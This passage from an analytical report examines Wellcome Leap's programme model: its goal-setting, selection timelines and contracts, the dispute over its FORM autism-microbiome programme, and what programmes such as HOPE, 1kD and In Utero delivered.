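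It is also much harder to check than it looks, because the goals don't specify a test or a scale, and a 20% improvement could be large or modest depending on which is used. Suppose the test of executive function works like an IQ test, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A child who goes from 100 to 120 moves from the middle to roughly the 91st percentile. If the test instead gives a child ten tries at a simple game, and the average child gets five right, a 20% improvement is one more correct try.

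The "80% of children" target is harder still to test, because no child can be both treated and untreated. A trial compares children who received the method with children who did not, and most easily measures the average difference. If the children start out about equal, a 20% gain in 80% of them raises the average by 16%, but so does an 80% gain in 20% of them. Leap mentions almost exactly this second pattern, for children at risk, and says that such methods are important but "not the sole focus". To tell the two patterns apart, researchers would have to compare the whole spread of scores in both groups, not just the averages.

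The goal also doesn't fully match the reason for it. The programme's case rests on the 20% of children who do worst, yet a method could meet the target exactly by helping only the other 80%. Leap did say that it wanted improvements at both levels, from underdeveloped to normal and from normal to good, but the target doesn't require both.

The prediction goal has a similar weakness. If "80% predictive validity" means being right about 80% of children, a doctor can achieve it without a test by telling every parent that their child will be fine, since 80% of children are. A stricter reading would require the test to catch 80% of the children who will struggle and clear 80% of those who won't. Of every 1,000 children, the test would then flag 160 of the 200 who will struggle and 160 of the 800 who won't. Half the flagged children would not go on to struggle, which might be acceptable if the next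 step is a cheap playgroup but not if it is a drug.

A three-year programme is also too short to follow most babies from birth to age three. A newborn who joined on the first day would turn three as the programme closed, and most babies join a study later than that. Leap allowed for this by letting teams check predictions against retrospective studies, which use data on children whom researchers have already followed. No such data exist for a new way of improving executive function, so a team testing one would have to start with toddlers, settle for an earlier sign of progress, or hope for the optional fourth year.

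Leap estimated that meeting the second goal could cut the risk of childhood obesity by nearly 20% and of encounters with crime by over 20%, but even meeting both goals would not prove this. The estimates assume that raising a child's score changes the outcomes that the score predicts. Poverty might partly cause both low executive function and later problems, in which case improving executive function would reduce those problems by less than the Dunedin figures suggest.

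The goal was still useful. It gave the manager a reason to prefer one proposal to another, and a numerical target leads people to ask how to measure it, which a phrase like "transform child development" does not. But a funder who copies the method should write down the test, comparison group and measurement date along with the percentage. Otherwise the people who ran the programme will choose all three at the end, when they know which choices would make it a success.

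### From announcement to decision

When the goal is ready, Leap publishes a programme announcement and invites applications from anywhere in the world. Most programmes offer about $50 million in total over three years, with a possible fourth year, and don't fix the number of awards in advance. For 1kD, Michigan State University's *Wellcome Announces Leap* (2021) lists three areas of work: measuring infants, modelling how their brains develop, and finding ways to screen and help large numbers of children.

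Applicants have 30 days to send an abstract. Wellcome Leap's *General Guidelines 2026* (2026) allow five pages for the summary and one for the budget. The summary must cover the target, the lines of work and how they depend on one another, the milestones, and the fallback plan. About two weeks later, Leap sends feedback and recommends whether to submit a full proposal. The advice isn't binding. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), written for 1kD, Leap told applicants they could submit a full proposal even if it had advised against it.

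Full proposals are due 30 days after the feedback, and Leap decides 30 days after that. Wellcome Leap's *Proposal Guidelines 2025* (2025) cap full proposals at 25 pages, with 12 for the main body, and require one page on how the work would reach the market or which partners would take it up.

Dugan and Gabriel give these intervals in their 2022 essay and conclude that teams are "off and running in under 100 days from the program announcement". But the intervals add up to 104 days (30 + 14 + 30 + 30), and the last one ends with a decision rather than the start of work.

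The dates of real calls support this. My Research Connect's *Program in Human Organs, Physiology and Engineering (HOPE) Launched* gives the timetable for HOPE, Leap's first programme, which aimed to engineer human tissues and organs. The University of California, Santa Cruz (UCSC) sends its researchers Leap's calls, and its notices cover three more: UCSC's *Open Call* (2021) for Delta Tissue, on predicting how a disease will progress; UCSC's *Open call* for FORM, on the gut microbes of mothers and infants; and UCSC's *Open Call* (2026) for Focused Antibiotics.

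| Programme | Abstracts due | Feedback | Full proposals due | Decision | Days from abstracts to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOPE | 1 Dec 2020 | 15 Dec | 13 Jan 2021 | 11 Feb | 72 |
| Delta Tissue | 17 May 2021 | 1 June | 1 July | 30 July | 74 |
| FORM | 14 Nov 2025 | 29 Nov | 29 Dec | 28 Jan 2026 | 75 |
| Focused Antibiotics | 15 May 2026 | 30 May | 29 June | 29 July | 75 |

Including the 30 days applicants get to write the abstract, the total is 102 to 105 days. For 1kD, Michigan State circulated the call on 11 March 2021, and on 30 June, 111 days later, the University of Cambridge (2021) congratulated one of its psychologists on being selected. The claim of under 100 days holds if the count starts when the abstracts arrive, which leaves about 25 days to sign contracts.

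Differences of a few days matter little when the Gates Foundation took almost two and a half years to choose its first winners. Leap's timetable has barely changed since its first call. Anyone budgeting around the model should allow four months rather than three.

The fast schedule makes for heavy work on both sides. HOPE drew 164 abstracts. At five pages each, that is 820 pages, or nearly 60 a day for two weeks, before anyone writes feedback. In Research Professional News' *The Wellcome Trust’s spinoff fund takes off*, Annie Moisan, HOPE's programme manager, said she expected to end up with 10 to 15 laboratories. If each abstract came from one laboratory, that is one in 11 at best. Gabriel said that short abstracts save researchers from spending too much time on a proposal. That is fair for those who drop out early, but anyone who applied to FORM had to write the full version between 29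 November and 29 December.

### Choosing teams and fitting them together

As at DARPA, the programme manager decides who gets the money; advisers comment, but no panel ranks the proposals. Dugan and Gabriel say the manager judges each proposal by what it could contribute to the programme's goal. The manager's freedom to choose later led to a public dispute over FORM.

The 1kD teams show why a manager might want it. A group at Princeton was to build computer models from rich recordings of babies' everyday lives, while one at Stanford grew human brain circuits from stem cells. A team at Baylor College of Medicine worked with infants' faecal samples and with mice carrying human gut microbes, and a company called BlueLight AI contributed methods from a branch of mathematics used to find shapes in data. A panel ranking these against one another would be comparing very different things, and its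 top five might all have been brain-scanning studies, whereas a manager can look for the missing piece. Dugan and Gabriel add that their way of choosing brings in more young researchers with unusual ideas, which is plausible, but they give no figures.

Leap prefers individuals and small teams to apply for the part they are good at, and doesn't ask them to form a consortium. It commits to bringing them together, with joint demonstrations every year. This spares researchers months of negotiating with potential partners and lets in small companies that big universities would not have thought to invite.

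The drawback is that the manager then has to combine the results. This was very hard for 1kD, whose first goal was a "fully integrated model" linking nutrition, gut microbes, genes, movement and social contact to executive function at age three. The University of Liverpool's *Kula Leap* describes one team that set out to study most of these in the same children at two African sites, but other teams studied different children, in places as different as Boston, Bangladesh and São Paulo. Their data can be combined in one model only if they measure executive function in the same way, so a manager has to impose a common test early, on scientists who may each prefer their own.

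### Signing the contract before there is a project

Dugan and Gabriel thought contracts were the biggest obstacle to speed. A funder and a university can take up to a year to agree on who owns inventions, who may publish what and who pays if something goes wrong. Leap therefore has each institution sign a master funding agreement once, in advance, for everyone who works there. When Leap later picks one of the institution's scientists, the two sides need to settle only the work and its cost, which they often do in days.

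The network began in January 2021 with 21 institutions and had passed 170 by late 2026. Signing early gives no advantage in selection. Institutions outside the network can be selected first and sign afterwards, and by 2022 all those selected this way had signed.

Under the terms Wellcome Leap describes, performers keep their inventions, and Leap gets a non-exclusive licence to use them for research and development, which it can pass on to other nonprofits to continue the work. Leap can read a paper 30 days before publication and delay it by another 30 days to allow time for a patent filing. If a performer does too little to bring a result to market, Leap can demand a plan, and if the effort is still inadequate six months later, it can take over the commercial work. Leap calls this an "extraordinary remedy" that it doesn't expect to use.

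Leap also describes the network as the largest of its kind in the world, with more than 1.5 million researchers. That figure covers every researcher at the organisations that signed, most of whom will never apply. The number of awards is a better guide to Leap's activity. Grantable's *Wellcome Leap Inc* (2026), which draws on American tax filings, counts 171 awards in the 2025 filing, with a median of about $687,000. That many awards a year justifies the work of agreeing standard terms with 170 organisations. A funder that expects to hire 15 teams once might do as well to have a good lawyer write a short contract.

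### Year one, and then perhaps years two and three

Wellcome Leap says it uses contracts instead of grants because the work changes as it goes along. Under them, Leap can stop after the first year, and a manager can change milestones, bring in a new team or let one leave. Managers can also stop paying a team that does good science but won't work properly with the others.

Either side can end a project on 30 days' notice if the research turns out not to be feasible. Leap can also end a project simply because it chooses to, but a performer cannot, since other teams may depend on its work. That is reasonable for the programme, but it puts the risk on universities, which may have relied on the money to hire a young researcher for three years.

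Leap plays this down to the institutions it wants to sign, telling them that it wouldn't intend to end a project at will in normal circumstances. Dugan and Gabriel's essay, however, presents parting after a year as one of the model's attractions. Both statements can be true if the contract covers the first year and makes the later ones an option, because letting an option lapse isn't the same as cancelling. The proposal guidelines do ask applicants to identify any options in the total cost. Still, a university should find out whether its later years are optional before it hires anyone.

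A year is also a short time to learn whether an idea works. If a 1kD team enrolled newborns in its first months, the oldest would be about a year old at the first review, which is two years too young for the test that matters. The manager could see whether families were staying in the study and whether the equipment worked in an ordinary home, but not whether the predictions were accurate. In a programme like this, the first go/no-go decision is mostly a judgement of the team's competence. Anyone who also wanted to judge the idea at that point would have to choose a goal with an earlier signal.

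### Seedlings and supported challenges

One of Leap's two other ways of spending money is a budget for seedlings, which, like DARPA's, go to projects that look very promising or that could grow into programmes. Leap described the budget in July 2022, when it announced that it had paid for monkey trials of a vaccine against a whole family of coronaviruses. Pamela Bjorkman, whose laboratory at the California Institute of Technology ran the study, said that Leap had approached her and that its money cut a two-year job to six months. Because Leap approached her, the work did not have to wait for a call for proposals.

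Leap used the other format, the supported challenge, for Quantum for Bio (Q4Bio), which it launched in 2023 to find out whether quantum computers could do anything useful for biology. An ordinary prize pays only the winner, so teams need their own money to compete, while an ordinary contract pays for the work whether or not it succeeds. Q4Bio combined the two, with $40 million for research and up to $10 million for prizes. Science & Enterprise reported that the first phase would support up to 12 teams for a year, with up to $1.5 million each, and that a review team would track their algorithms.

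The $5 million grand prize required a team to beat the best ordinary computers on a problem in health. A $2 million prize was open to any team that ran its application on a quantum computer with more than 50 qubits (the basic units of such a machine) and showed a clear path to beating ordinary computers later. In April 2026, after 30 months, Leap announced one winner of the $2 million prize.

The prize format suits a question whose answer may be "not yet". Leap paid the researchers for finding that out and kept most of the prize money. It also had to define success with some care, in qubits and the number of steps a program runs, because vague prize rules lead to disputes. The 1kD goals would have been better if Leap had defined them with the same care.

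### Who leaves, and who stays

Leap now lists 1kD as complete, and Wellcome hopes the programme's tools will reach parents and other caregivers by 2030. Programme managers are supposed to leave when their programmes end. Leap hires them for three or four years and warns them on its *Our team* page not to "plan to come for a career". The page lists seven past managers. Baines, however, went on from 1kD to run FORM.

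The rule doesn't apply to Leap's leadership. DARPA had 18 directors in the 51 years before Dugan took over in 2009, an average of less than three years each. She has now run Leap for more than six. Gabriel, Leap's first chief operating officer, is not listed in the tax filings after 2023. Richard Wooldridge, who had run fast-delivery operations at Amazon, now has the job. Richard Gillingwater, a former banker and civil servant, replaced Jay Flatley, the founding chair, in 2026.

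Leap's board knows this is a problem. In the text for the 2024 award, it asked for steady money over five years, partly to build enough depth of talent for "future succession planning" and so begin to reduce "one of Leap's key risks". HSARPA's history suggests it was right to worry. Dugan's successor will have to defend the managers' freedom to the board without having built Leap. The money runs out in November 2030, the year by which Wellcome wants its breakthroughs. If Dugan stays until then, Wellcome may have to replace her, judge Leap and decide whether to keep funding it, all at about the same time.

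## Selecting teams without peer review: the dispute over Wellcome Leap's autism programme

In October 2025 Wellcome Leap announced Foundations of a Resilient Microbiome (FORM), a $50 million programme on whether the microbes in a baby's gut contribute to autism. It is the second programme Holly Baines has managed for Leap, after 1kD. As usual at Leap, no panel ranked the proposals. By March 2026 a prominent critic had attacked FORM's premise and two of the scientists Leap had chosen.

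### The hypothesis and the 75% target

The gut microbiome, the community of bacteria and other microbes in the intestines, takes shape during the first two years of life. Wellcome Leap suggested in its original announcement, *Foundations of a Resilient Microbiome*, that maternal obesity, caesarean births and antibiotics were together disrupting this process while the brain was developing. American autism diagnoses had risen from 1 in 150 children in the early 2000s to 1 in 31. Leap accepted that doctors now diagnose milder cases and that people are more aware of autism, but thought the rise was large enough to suggest another cause, and too fast for that cause to be genetic.

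Much of the evidence came from mice. When pregnant mice ate a high-fat diet, their male pups had different gut microbes and behaved differently towards other mice. Leap also cited an unpublished experiment from 1kD. Researchers gave microbes from different human infants to mice that had none of their own, and the mice then differed in social and cognitive behaviour. Outsiders could not check that experiment, and it came from the programme Baines had just run.

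Leap wanted to find out whether it was feasible to cut the number of children with severe autism-related difficulties by up to 75%. That was ambitious even on its own figures. It counted about 60% of autistic children as severe and assumed that the microbiome accounted for 10% to 50% of all autism cases. So out of 100 autistic children, 60 would be severe and at most 50 would have autism caused by the microbiome. Even if all 50 were severe, a treatment that worked for 80% of them, Leap's minimum aim, would help 40 of the 60, or 67%. If the microbiome accounted for only 10 cases, the treatment would help at most 8 of the 60, or 13%.

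FORM runs three lines of work at the same time. Some teams look for a causal link, others develop tests to identify children at risk, and others develop treatments. The last two groups are spending money before anyone knows whether the link exists.

### Objections to the premise

Within two weeks of the announcement, Dorothy Bishop, an emeritus professor of developmental neuropsychology at the University of Oxford, published the blog post *A LEAP into the future, or off a cliff* (2025). She objected that Leap had set aside the ordinary explanations for the rise in diagnoses without citing any research. Doctors now diagnose autism in children who would once have had a different diagnosis or none, and parents may seek a diagnosis because it can bring help at school. If these changes explained the whole rise, the microbiome could still matter, but Leap would lose its main reason to look for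 a recent cause.

Bishop also checked the references. Leap had written that babies exposed to antibiotics in their first six months may be twice as likely to develop autism as those exposed later. The paper it cited is about babies' gut microbes and, according to Bishop, doesn't mention autism. Leap may have used the wrong reference number, because the next sentence cites a different paper, on antibiotics and children's later health. But Leap kept the citation when it revised the announcement in November.

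Bishop's most telling objection was to Leap's lower limit of 10% for the share of autism caused by the microbiome. She thought a realistic lower limit was zero, but Leap had planned to measure the share without allowing for that result.

She also warned that a screening test for a rare condition produces mostly false alarms. False alarms would be a bigger problem than in 1kD, because only about 19 children in 1,000 will have severe autism. If a test was right 90% of the time, both for children with severe autism and for those without it, it would correctly flag 17 of those 1,000 children and wrongly flag 98, so only about one flagged child in seven would have the condition. Leap planned a cheaper screen before the diagnostic test, which would reduce the false alarms but also miss some children with severe autism.

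On 13 November, Mitchell, Dahly and Bishop (2026) published a broader critique in the journal Neuron, *Conceptual and methodological flaws undermine claims of a link*. They concluded that none of the human studies, mouse experiments or clinical trials adequately support the idea that the microbiome helps to cause autism. In The Transmitter's interview *Going against the gut*, Kevin Mitchell, a geneticist at Trinity College Dublin, explained that many studies found some difference between the gut microbes of autistic and other people, but contradicted one another about what it was. The two larger studies that compared autistic children with their siblings, who share a home and many genes, found no difference.

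Mitchell was just as sceptical of the treatment trials. Three had given autistic people microbes from healthy donors and reported improvements, but they had 18 to 49 participants and no placebo group. A larger trial, with about 50 people in each group, found no effect. Mitchell also thinks autism may alter the gut microbiome, rather than the reverse, because autistic people often eat differently. Trinity College Dublin's *Link between gut microbiome and autism not backed by science, researchers say* quotes him as saying the evidence for this is stronger.

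FORM partly addresses this last point. It draws on studies that collected babies' stool samples from birth to age two, usually before a diagnosis. *Research progress on the microbiota-gut-brain axis in autism spectrum disorder*, a review of the field, recommends this design for separating cause from effect. Something else, such as an illness in pregnancy, could still affect both the microbes and the brain.

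### The replies, and a rewritten announcement

John Cryan, a neuroscientist at University College Cork, agreed that it was important to say when people had hyped research beyond the evidence. But he told Science that the review concentrated on highly cited papers and overlooked stronger recent work (O'Grady, 2025). His example was a trial in which 43 autistic children took either a probiotic or a placebo. The probiotic improved some social behaviour but left other autistic behaviours unchanged. Cryan said the field still needed larger trials. He has a stake in the argument because he co-authored two papers that Leap cites.

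Shelly Buffington of Baylor College of Medicine, whom Leap later funded, told DeMarco in *Criticism of Autism-Gut Microbiome Research Sparks Pushback* that the critics had misunderstood the field. Buffington had found in 2016 that the same species of bacterium improved social behaviour in mice, so the children's trial was the kind of follow-up Mitchell said was missing. Buffington thought the field's main question was whether the microbiome could modify risk or serve as a target for treatment, rather than causation.

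That is a reasonable defence of the field, but it defends FORM poorly because FORM's original announcement was about causes. A probiotic could ease some of a child's difficulties even if microbes played no part in causing them.

Wellcome Leap rewrote the announcement, possibly in response to the review. Its *Foundations of a Resilient Microbiome* (2025) is dated 14 November, the day after the review appeared.

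| Subject | October version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of causation | Animal studies "provide the causal link" | Direct causation "has not been established" |
| Share of autism due to the microbiome | 10% to 50% | "the proportion (if any)" |
| Who the 75% reduction applies to | All children who would have severe difficulties | Those whose difficulties "may be microbiome attributable" |

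The new version adds that the teams should "prove or disprove causation". It doesn't explain the changes. Leap also toned down Baines's biography, which had credited 1kD with a "breakthrough" diagnostic and therapeutic. It now refers to emerging capabilities that could help "if validated".

These are improvements, and they came quickly. But 14 November was also the deadline for abstracts, so applicants had prepared theirs for a programme that assumed a link. The new target is also much easier to meet, because a treatment that worked for 80% of the affected children would reach it even if those children were only 1% of autistic children. Leap did not say how small that share would have to be for it to stop developing treatments.

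### Adams and Mazmanian

Leap's programme page lists 14 lead scientists. In March 2026 Bishop criticised two of them, James Adams and Sarkis Mazmanian, in *Update on Wellcome LEAP's $50 million program on autism and the microbiome*. She could not find details of their FORM projects, so she objected to their track records.

Adams, a professor at Arizona State University whose daughter is autistic, led one of the small trials without a placebo group. Eighteen autistic children took an antibiotic for two weeks, had their bowels flushed, and then received microbes from healthy donors for seven or eight weeks. Their parents reported improvements in their gut problems and autism symptoms. The researchers had registered the trial as a test of safety, tolerability and feasibility, but their 2017 paper said it would also evaluate effectiveness. Bishop documents the change by quoting both texts. Her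 judgement that it was misleading is fair, since children may improve as they grow up and parents may see what they hope to see. She acknowledges that the researchers said a randomised trial was still needed.

Adams and his colleagues have since run trials of that kind. The US Army's medical research command funded Adams to run a randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled trial with 84 autistic adults. The team says autism symptoms improved more in the treatment group than in the placebo group, according to New Atlas. Rosa Krajmalnik-Brown, who works with Adams, told DeMarco in November 2025 that they had completed one blinded trial in adults and one in children but had not yet published them. If the results hold up, Bishop's criticism of the early work will matter much less.

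Adams also has a commercial interest in the hypothesis. National Geographic's *Could the Gut Microbiome Be Linked to Autism?* (2026) reports that a company he founded has launched a urine test for autism, which measures substances that gut microbes produce. This breaks no rule, since Leap encourages its performers to commercialise their results, but it is a reason for someone else to check the link between gut microbes and autism.

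Mazmanian, a microbiologist at the California Institute of Technology, is a more established figure. In 2019 his group reported that mice given gut microbes from autistic boys behaved in autism-like ways. The donors were five autistic boys and three others, and each boy's microbes went into at least eight mice. Thomas Lumley, a statistician at the University of Auckland, found that the researchers appeared to have analysed the mice as if each had a different donor, which exaggerated the size of the experiment. *Study of microbiome's importance in autism triggers swift backlash* (Zeliadt, 2019) reports that only one of three differences remained significant in Lumley's reanalysis. Mazmanian said the team had found no errors in its statistics and had asked several statisticians to look again.

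In early 2026 other researchers found duplicated numbers in the data for two more of Mazmanian's mouse studies, on Parkinson's disease and anxiety. In the Parkinson's study, half of the ten data points in one group were identical to those in another. Mazmanian told The Transmitter (*Data duplications flagged in highly cited gut-brain studies*) that these were "inadvertent errors" which did not change any conclusions, and that the team was working with the journals to correct them. A co-author of the anxiety study said its conclusions held after the team corrected the values. Bishop thinks the duplications reduce confidence in the studies. The journals were still looking into the duplications in March.

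Bishop also points out that a company Mazmanian co-founded completed a trial of an autism drug in 2023 and that she could find no report of the results. She assumes they were disappointing, which is plausible but a guess.

None of this shows that the two FORM projects are unsound, and two scientists out of 14 are a small part of the programme. The University of Cambridge's team, for example, is studying useful substances that gut bacteria produce. But FORM relies on mouse behaviour to test its treatments, and Mazmanian's group is now correcting errors in mouse behaviour data.

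### Would a panel have chosen better?

A peer-review panel might well have funded the same people. By Mitchell's count, American federal agencies have spent $20 million to $25 million a year since 2018 on projects that mention both autism and the microbiome. Bishop herself notes that the National Institutes of Health, which relies on peer review, has funded Mazmanian well. The disputed papers also appeared in leading peer-reviewed journals. Microbiome researchers would probably have shared Baines's premise if they had made up the panel, while a panel of critics like Bishop would have rejected nearly everything.

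In any case, reviewers normally judge how well a proposal answers the funder's question, and FORM's weakness was in the question. Leap may show proposals to reviewers it designates and may use AI systems to help assess them, but only after it has chosen the premise. Nobody outside Leap had to test the idea before it received the $50 million, which over three years is about two-thirds of the annual federal figure.

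The case for letting one manager choose is still strong, but a manager's conviction is worth more when the first experiment can prove it wrong. Dan Wattendorf's mRNA programme at DARPA would probably have done badly with a review panel, but an experiment could settle whether the idea worked by measuring antibodies. Baines faced a large literature in which some of the better-controlled studies had found nothing, and no single quick experiment could settle the question.

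Mitchell, who remains unconvinced by the evidence, told National Geographic in November 2026 that the idea was speculative but "not a pseudoscientific hypothesis". Researchers more sympathetic to it have also become careful. In *The gut microbiome as a modifiable contributor to autism spectrum disorder*, Sclabassi, Hur and colleagues (2026) write that the evidence does not support treating the microbiome as a single cause. Leap can reasonably fund research on a question this uncertain, provided it finds out early if the research is failing.

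### Testing the premise without losing the speed

The cheapest check is to pay a few outsiders, including at least one known sceptic, to criticise a programme's premise before the call goes out. Two weeks should be enough, since Bishop, who was unpaid, found the 10% problem and the wrong citation in that time. The manager would publish the critique with a reply and could still go ahead. Applicants would then know which objections to address. With this check, Leap would not have had to rewrite its announcement on the day abstracts were due.

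Bishop proposed spending 1% of the budget, or $500,000, on repeating the studies that the programme is based on. The researchers would publish their methods and analysis plan beforehand, so that they could not adjust them to get a better result. The unpublished 1kD experiment would be a good one to repeat first. These studies could run alongside the rest of the programme, though $500,000 would not pay for many of them.

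A first-year test designed to refute the hypothesis would be even more useful. FORM needs data on about 15,000 children, of whom some 480 would be autistic, and most of the samples should already be in freezers because Leap won't pay to collect new ones. The teams could use some of the children's data to build a model that predicts who will develop severe autism, and publish it. An independent statistician would then test the model on children whose data the teams had never seen. If microbes predicted autism no better than family history, sex and diet, that would count heavily against the hypothesis. If they predicted it better, that wouldn't prove that microbes cause autism, but it would justify another year.

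Leap would have to decide in advance what result would make it stop. Mitchell and colleagues complain that research topics rarely have a "stop rule", and that researchers respond to negative results by making their theories more complicated. Someone other than the programme manager should also judge the result, since a manager who has built a programme around an idea is badly placed to conclude that it has failed.

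Such a test need not delay the programme, because all the work can start together. If Leap spends its $50 million evenly over the three years and the three lines of work, diagnostic tests and treatments will together cost about $11 million a year. If the hypothesis fails after one year, Leap could stop funding both and save about $22 million. FORM's teams were due to start around the end of February 2026, so Leap still has time to add the test before their first year ends.

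## What Wellcome Leap's programmes delivered

FORM's teams are still in their first year, but eight of Leap's earlier programmes have run long enough for a fair comparison of goals and results. Leap published the goals in advance, though the results are harder to find. Leap mostly describes them in its own stories and press releases, and on its web page *emerging breakthroughs* (2026), about a two-day showcase it held in San Francisco for teams from five programmes. Wellcome's *Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2024) gives figures for one programme, 1kD. Funded teams have also published scientific papers, but a paper usually covers one team's experiment and gives little indication of how near the whole programme came to its target.

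The eight programmes cost roughly $400 million in total, assuming Leap's usual $45 million to $60 million each. MCPsych is short for Multi-Channel Psych. R3, or RNA Readiness + Response, was a joint programme with the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development.

| Programme | Goal | Money | Result | Who reports it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOPE (organs and immune models) | Double the predictive value of preclinical trials; point to a transplantable kidney within ten years | $50m | Engineered kidney tissue; no figure for predictive value | Leap, with related papers | Ten years end around 2030 |
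| 1kD (infant development) | Predict executive function at three by the first birthday, with 80% validity; improve it by 20% in 80% of children | $45m | Prediction with "over 90 percent accuracy"; gains of over 20% from gut microbes, probably in mice | Wellcome | Complete; products in development |
| Delta Tissue (disease progression) | Predict how a disease will progress | Probably $45m–$60m | None at the 2026 showcase | Nobody | Unclear |
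| MCPsych (depression) | Sort patients with 80% accuracy; double the number who get an effective treatment first time | $50m | Software for choosing treatments | Wellcome Leap | Product in development |
| R3 (RNA manufacturing) | A network of small factories for RNA medicines | Probably $45m–$60m | Two automated manufacturing systems | Wellcome Leap | Products in development |
| In Utero (stillbirth) | Predict well enough to halve stillbirths without more early deliveries | $50m | A blood marker at 12 weeks; a claim of over 80% accuracy | Leap; one peer-reviewed study supports part of the claim | Research over; effect on stillbirths untested |
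| SAVE (surgical training) | Shorten and improve training; let people who are not doctors operate | Probably $45m–$60m | A simulator, a low-cost surgical kit and two diagnostic tests | Wellcome Leap | Products in development |
| Q4Bio (quantum computing) | Beat ordinary computers on a health problem | $50m | One $2m prize; nobody won the $5m prize | Leap and a finalist's university | Ended in April 2026 |

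### HOPE: better drug tests and a new kidney

Leap started its HOPE programme because animal tests often fail to predict how treatments will work in people. According to Wellcome Leap's *HOPE*, 90% of treatments that succeed in animals fail in people, with about half of those failures because the treatments don't work and about 30% because they are toxic. The programme's first goal was to create lab-grown human organs with a immune response realistic enough to double the "predictive value" of preclinical trials, the tests done before people take a drug.

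If one drug in ten that passes animal tests works in people, doubling the predictive value means getting to two in ten. Leap could have checked for this within the programme by testing old drugs, whose results in people are already known, on the new organs. But it would have needed many drugs, because about 85 would have to pass the new test to give researchers an 80% chance of telling a true success rate of 20% from the old 10%.

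Leap doesn't claim to have done this. In its summary of the programme, *A mouse is not a human, and dialysis is not a kidney*, Leap writes that HOPE "bioengineered new functional organs, at scale", but says only that it "aimed to create better platforms" for predicting immune responses. The summary gives no figure for predictive value before or after the programme.

The second goal concerned kidney failure. Leap said that 35% of dialysis patients survive the nearly five-year wait for a transplant. HOPE was to demonstrate "the advances necessary" to double five-year survival, and to point to a fully transplantable, non-rejected kidney within ten years. These are odd goals for an organisation that prides itself on measurement, because nobody can say exactly when a programme has pointed to such a kidney.

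The published work is interesting but far from use in patients. One HOPE project, at the Institute for Bioengineering of Catalonia (IBEC) in Barcelona, ran from April 2021 to March 2024. hPSCreg's *Engineering functional human kidneys and urinary tracts* lists its objectives as growing kidney tissue from stem cells, connecting it to a urinary tract, giving it blood vessels, and using it to improve excretion in mice with failing kidneys. Even complete success would therefore have been shown only in mice. An IBEC team has also put human kidney organoids, small clumps of cells that copy part of an organ's structure, into pig kidneys that a machine kept alive outside the body. Technology Networks describes that as the result of more than a decade of research, so Leap's three-year project can have been only part of it.

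A second line of work shows how hard the "non-rejected" part of the goal is. In 2022 Leap publicised kidney tissue that laboratories at Harvard and Massachusetts General Hospital had assembled from organoids. In *Exploring immune response toward transplanted human kidney tissues assembled from organoid building blocks*, researchers transplanted tissue of this kind into mice that carried another person's immune cells. The immune cells invaded the tissue, damaged its small blood vessels and killed kidney cells, much as they do when a patient rejects a donor's kidney. The immunosuppressant rapamycin greatly reduced the reaction.

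Leap may not have funded that study, but the findings are relevant to both of HOPE's goals. A patient who received such kidney tissue would probably still need anti-rejection drugs, which is sobering for the kidney goal. The findings are mildly encouraging for drug testing because the animals responded somewhat as people do, though the evidence comes only from mice.

HOPE's manager also used the freedom to add teams. Trestle Biotherapeutics, a San Diego company working on kidney tissue, joined in May 2023, two years after the Barcelona project began. In its announcement, Trestle restated the aim as tissue that could restore enough function to take patients off dialysis. That target is clearer than the original, and Leap could still meet it before the ten years are up. The first goal did not have that extra time, and Leap has not shown that it reached it.

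### 1kD: the right numbers, but whose?

Wellcome reports that 1kD exceeded its 80% target for predicting executive function. It says playrooms with built-in cameras and microphones achieved "over 90 percent accuracy" in three culturally different populations and were twice as good as existing tools at identifying infants at risk.

Wellcome cites no paper for this, and the number is hard to interpret without one. About 200 of every 1,000 children will struggle, so a test that missed half of them but raised no false alarms would still classify 900 children correctly, or 90%.

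The timing is also tight. Leap chose its teams in mid-2021, and Wellcome's report covers the year to September 2024. A child who had turned three by then had turned one by September 2022, so a team would have had to assess that child within about 15 months of winning its contract. That is possible, and some teams may have used recordings from older studies. But Wellcome refers only to "executive function formation" and does not give the age at which the forecasts were checked.

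Wellcome also reports a figure that matches the second goal, improvements of more than 20% from a "targeted microbial intervention", but it doesn't say whose behaviour improved. Mice are by far the most likely subjects. The best-known 1kD experiment put infants' gut microbes into mice, and Wellcome expected the resulting food supplements to be ready for phase 1, the first stage of testing in people, only by 2026. The report gives no improvement figure for children who used the playrooms. 1kD may well have met its first goal, but Wellcome has not shown that it met the second.

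### In Utero and the 80% blood test

About two million babies are stillborn each year. The In Utero programme aimed to halve stillbirths "without increasing provider-initiated delivery", meaning induced labour and planned caesareans, by accurately predicting how pregnancies were developing. Its programme manager was Sarah Stock, a practising obstetrician. Wellcome Leap's *In Utero* lists 19 lead researchers, whose methods ranged from blood tests to sensors for a baby's movements.

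The second half of that goal matters as much as the first because doctors can always cut stillbirths by delivering more babies early. Leap cited an estimate that when delivery is offered at 39 weeks, more than a thousand women have an induction or caesarean for each stillbirth prevented. Early birth also carries risks for the child. In Utero needed tests that would find the few pregnancies in danger, so that doctors could avoid intervening in the rest.

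In September 2025 Wellcome Leap announced evidence that a blood test could predict three conditions that can lead to stillbirth "with greater than 80 percent accuracy, as early as 12 weeks". They were fetal growth restriction (a baby growing too slowly), pre-eclampsia (a dangerous rise in the mother's blood pressure) and gestational diabetes. Leap gave no reference. Sands, a British stillbirth charity, repeated the figure but applied it to "new blood tests and scans" together, and left diabetes out of its examples. Sands has ties to the programme, since Stock is one of its trustees and Gordon Smith, who led the Cambridge work on blood tests, is one of its ambassadors.

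The closest published study, *Isthmin-2 is a first-trimester predictor of preeclampsia and fetal growth restriction* (Miao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), appeared a year later in Nature Medicine. It used blood that a Cambridge hospital had collected from first-time mothers between 2008 and 2013. The researchers measured 2,904 proteins in samples taken at about 12 weeks of pregnancy, and compared 223 women who later had severe or early pre-eclampsia, a growth-restricted baby or both with 242 women who had neither. Low levels of one protein, isthmin-2, stood out, ranking first of the 2,904 for three of the four outcomes studied and second for the fourth.

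This finding is strong because isthmin-2 did better than five proteins already studied as early warnings, and it held up in a second Cambridge group and a Swedish one. The team also has a good idea why it works. In early pregnancy, cells from the placenta burrow into the wall of the uterus to reach the mother's blood supply, and in both conditions they don't get deep enough. When the researchers switched off isthmin-2 in placental stem cells, the cells stopped invading. Cambridge University Hospitals' *Pregnancy study finds ‘red flag’ that could lead to test for pre-eclampsia* credits Leap as the main funder.

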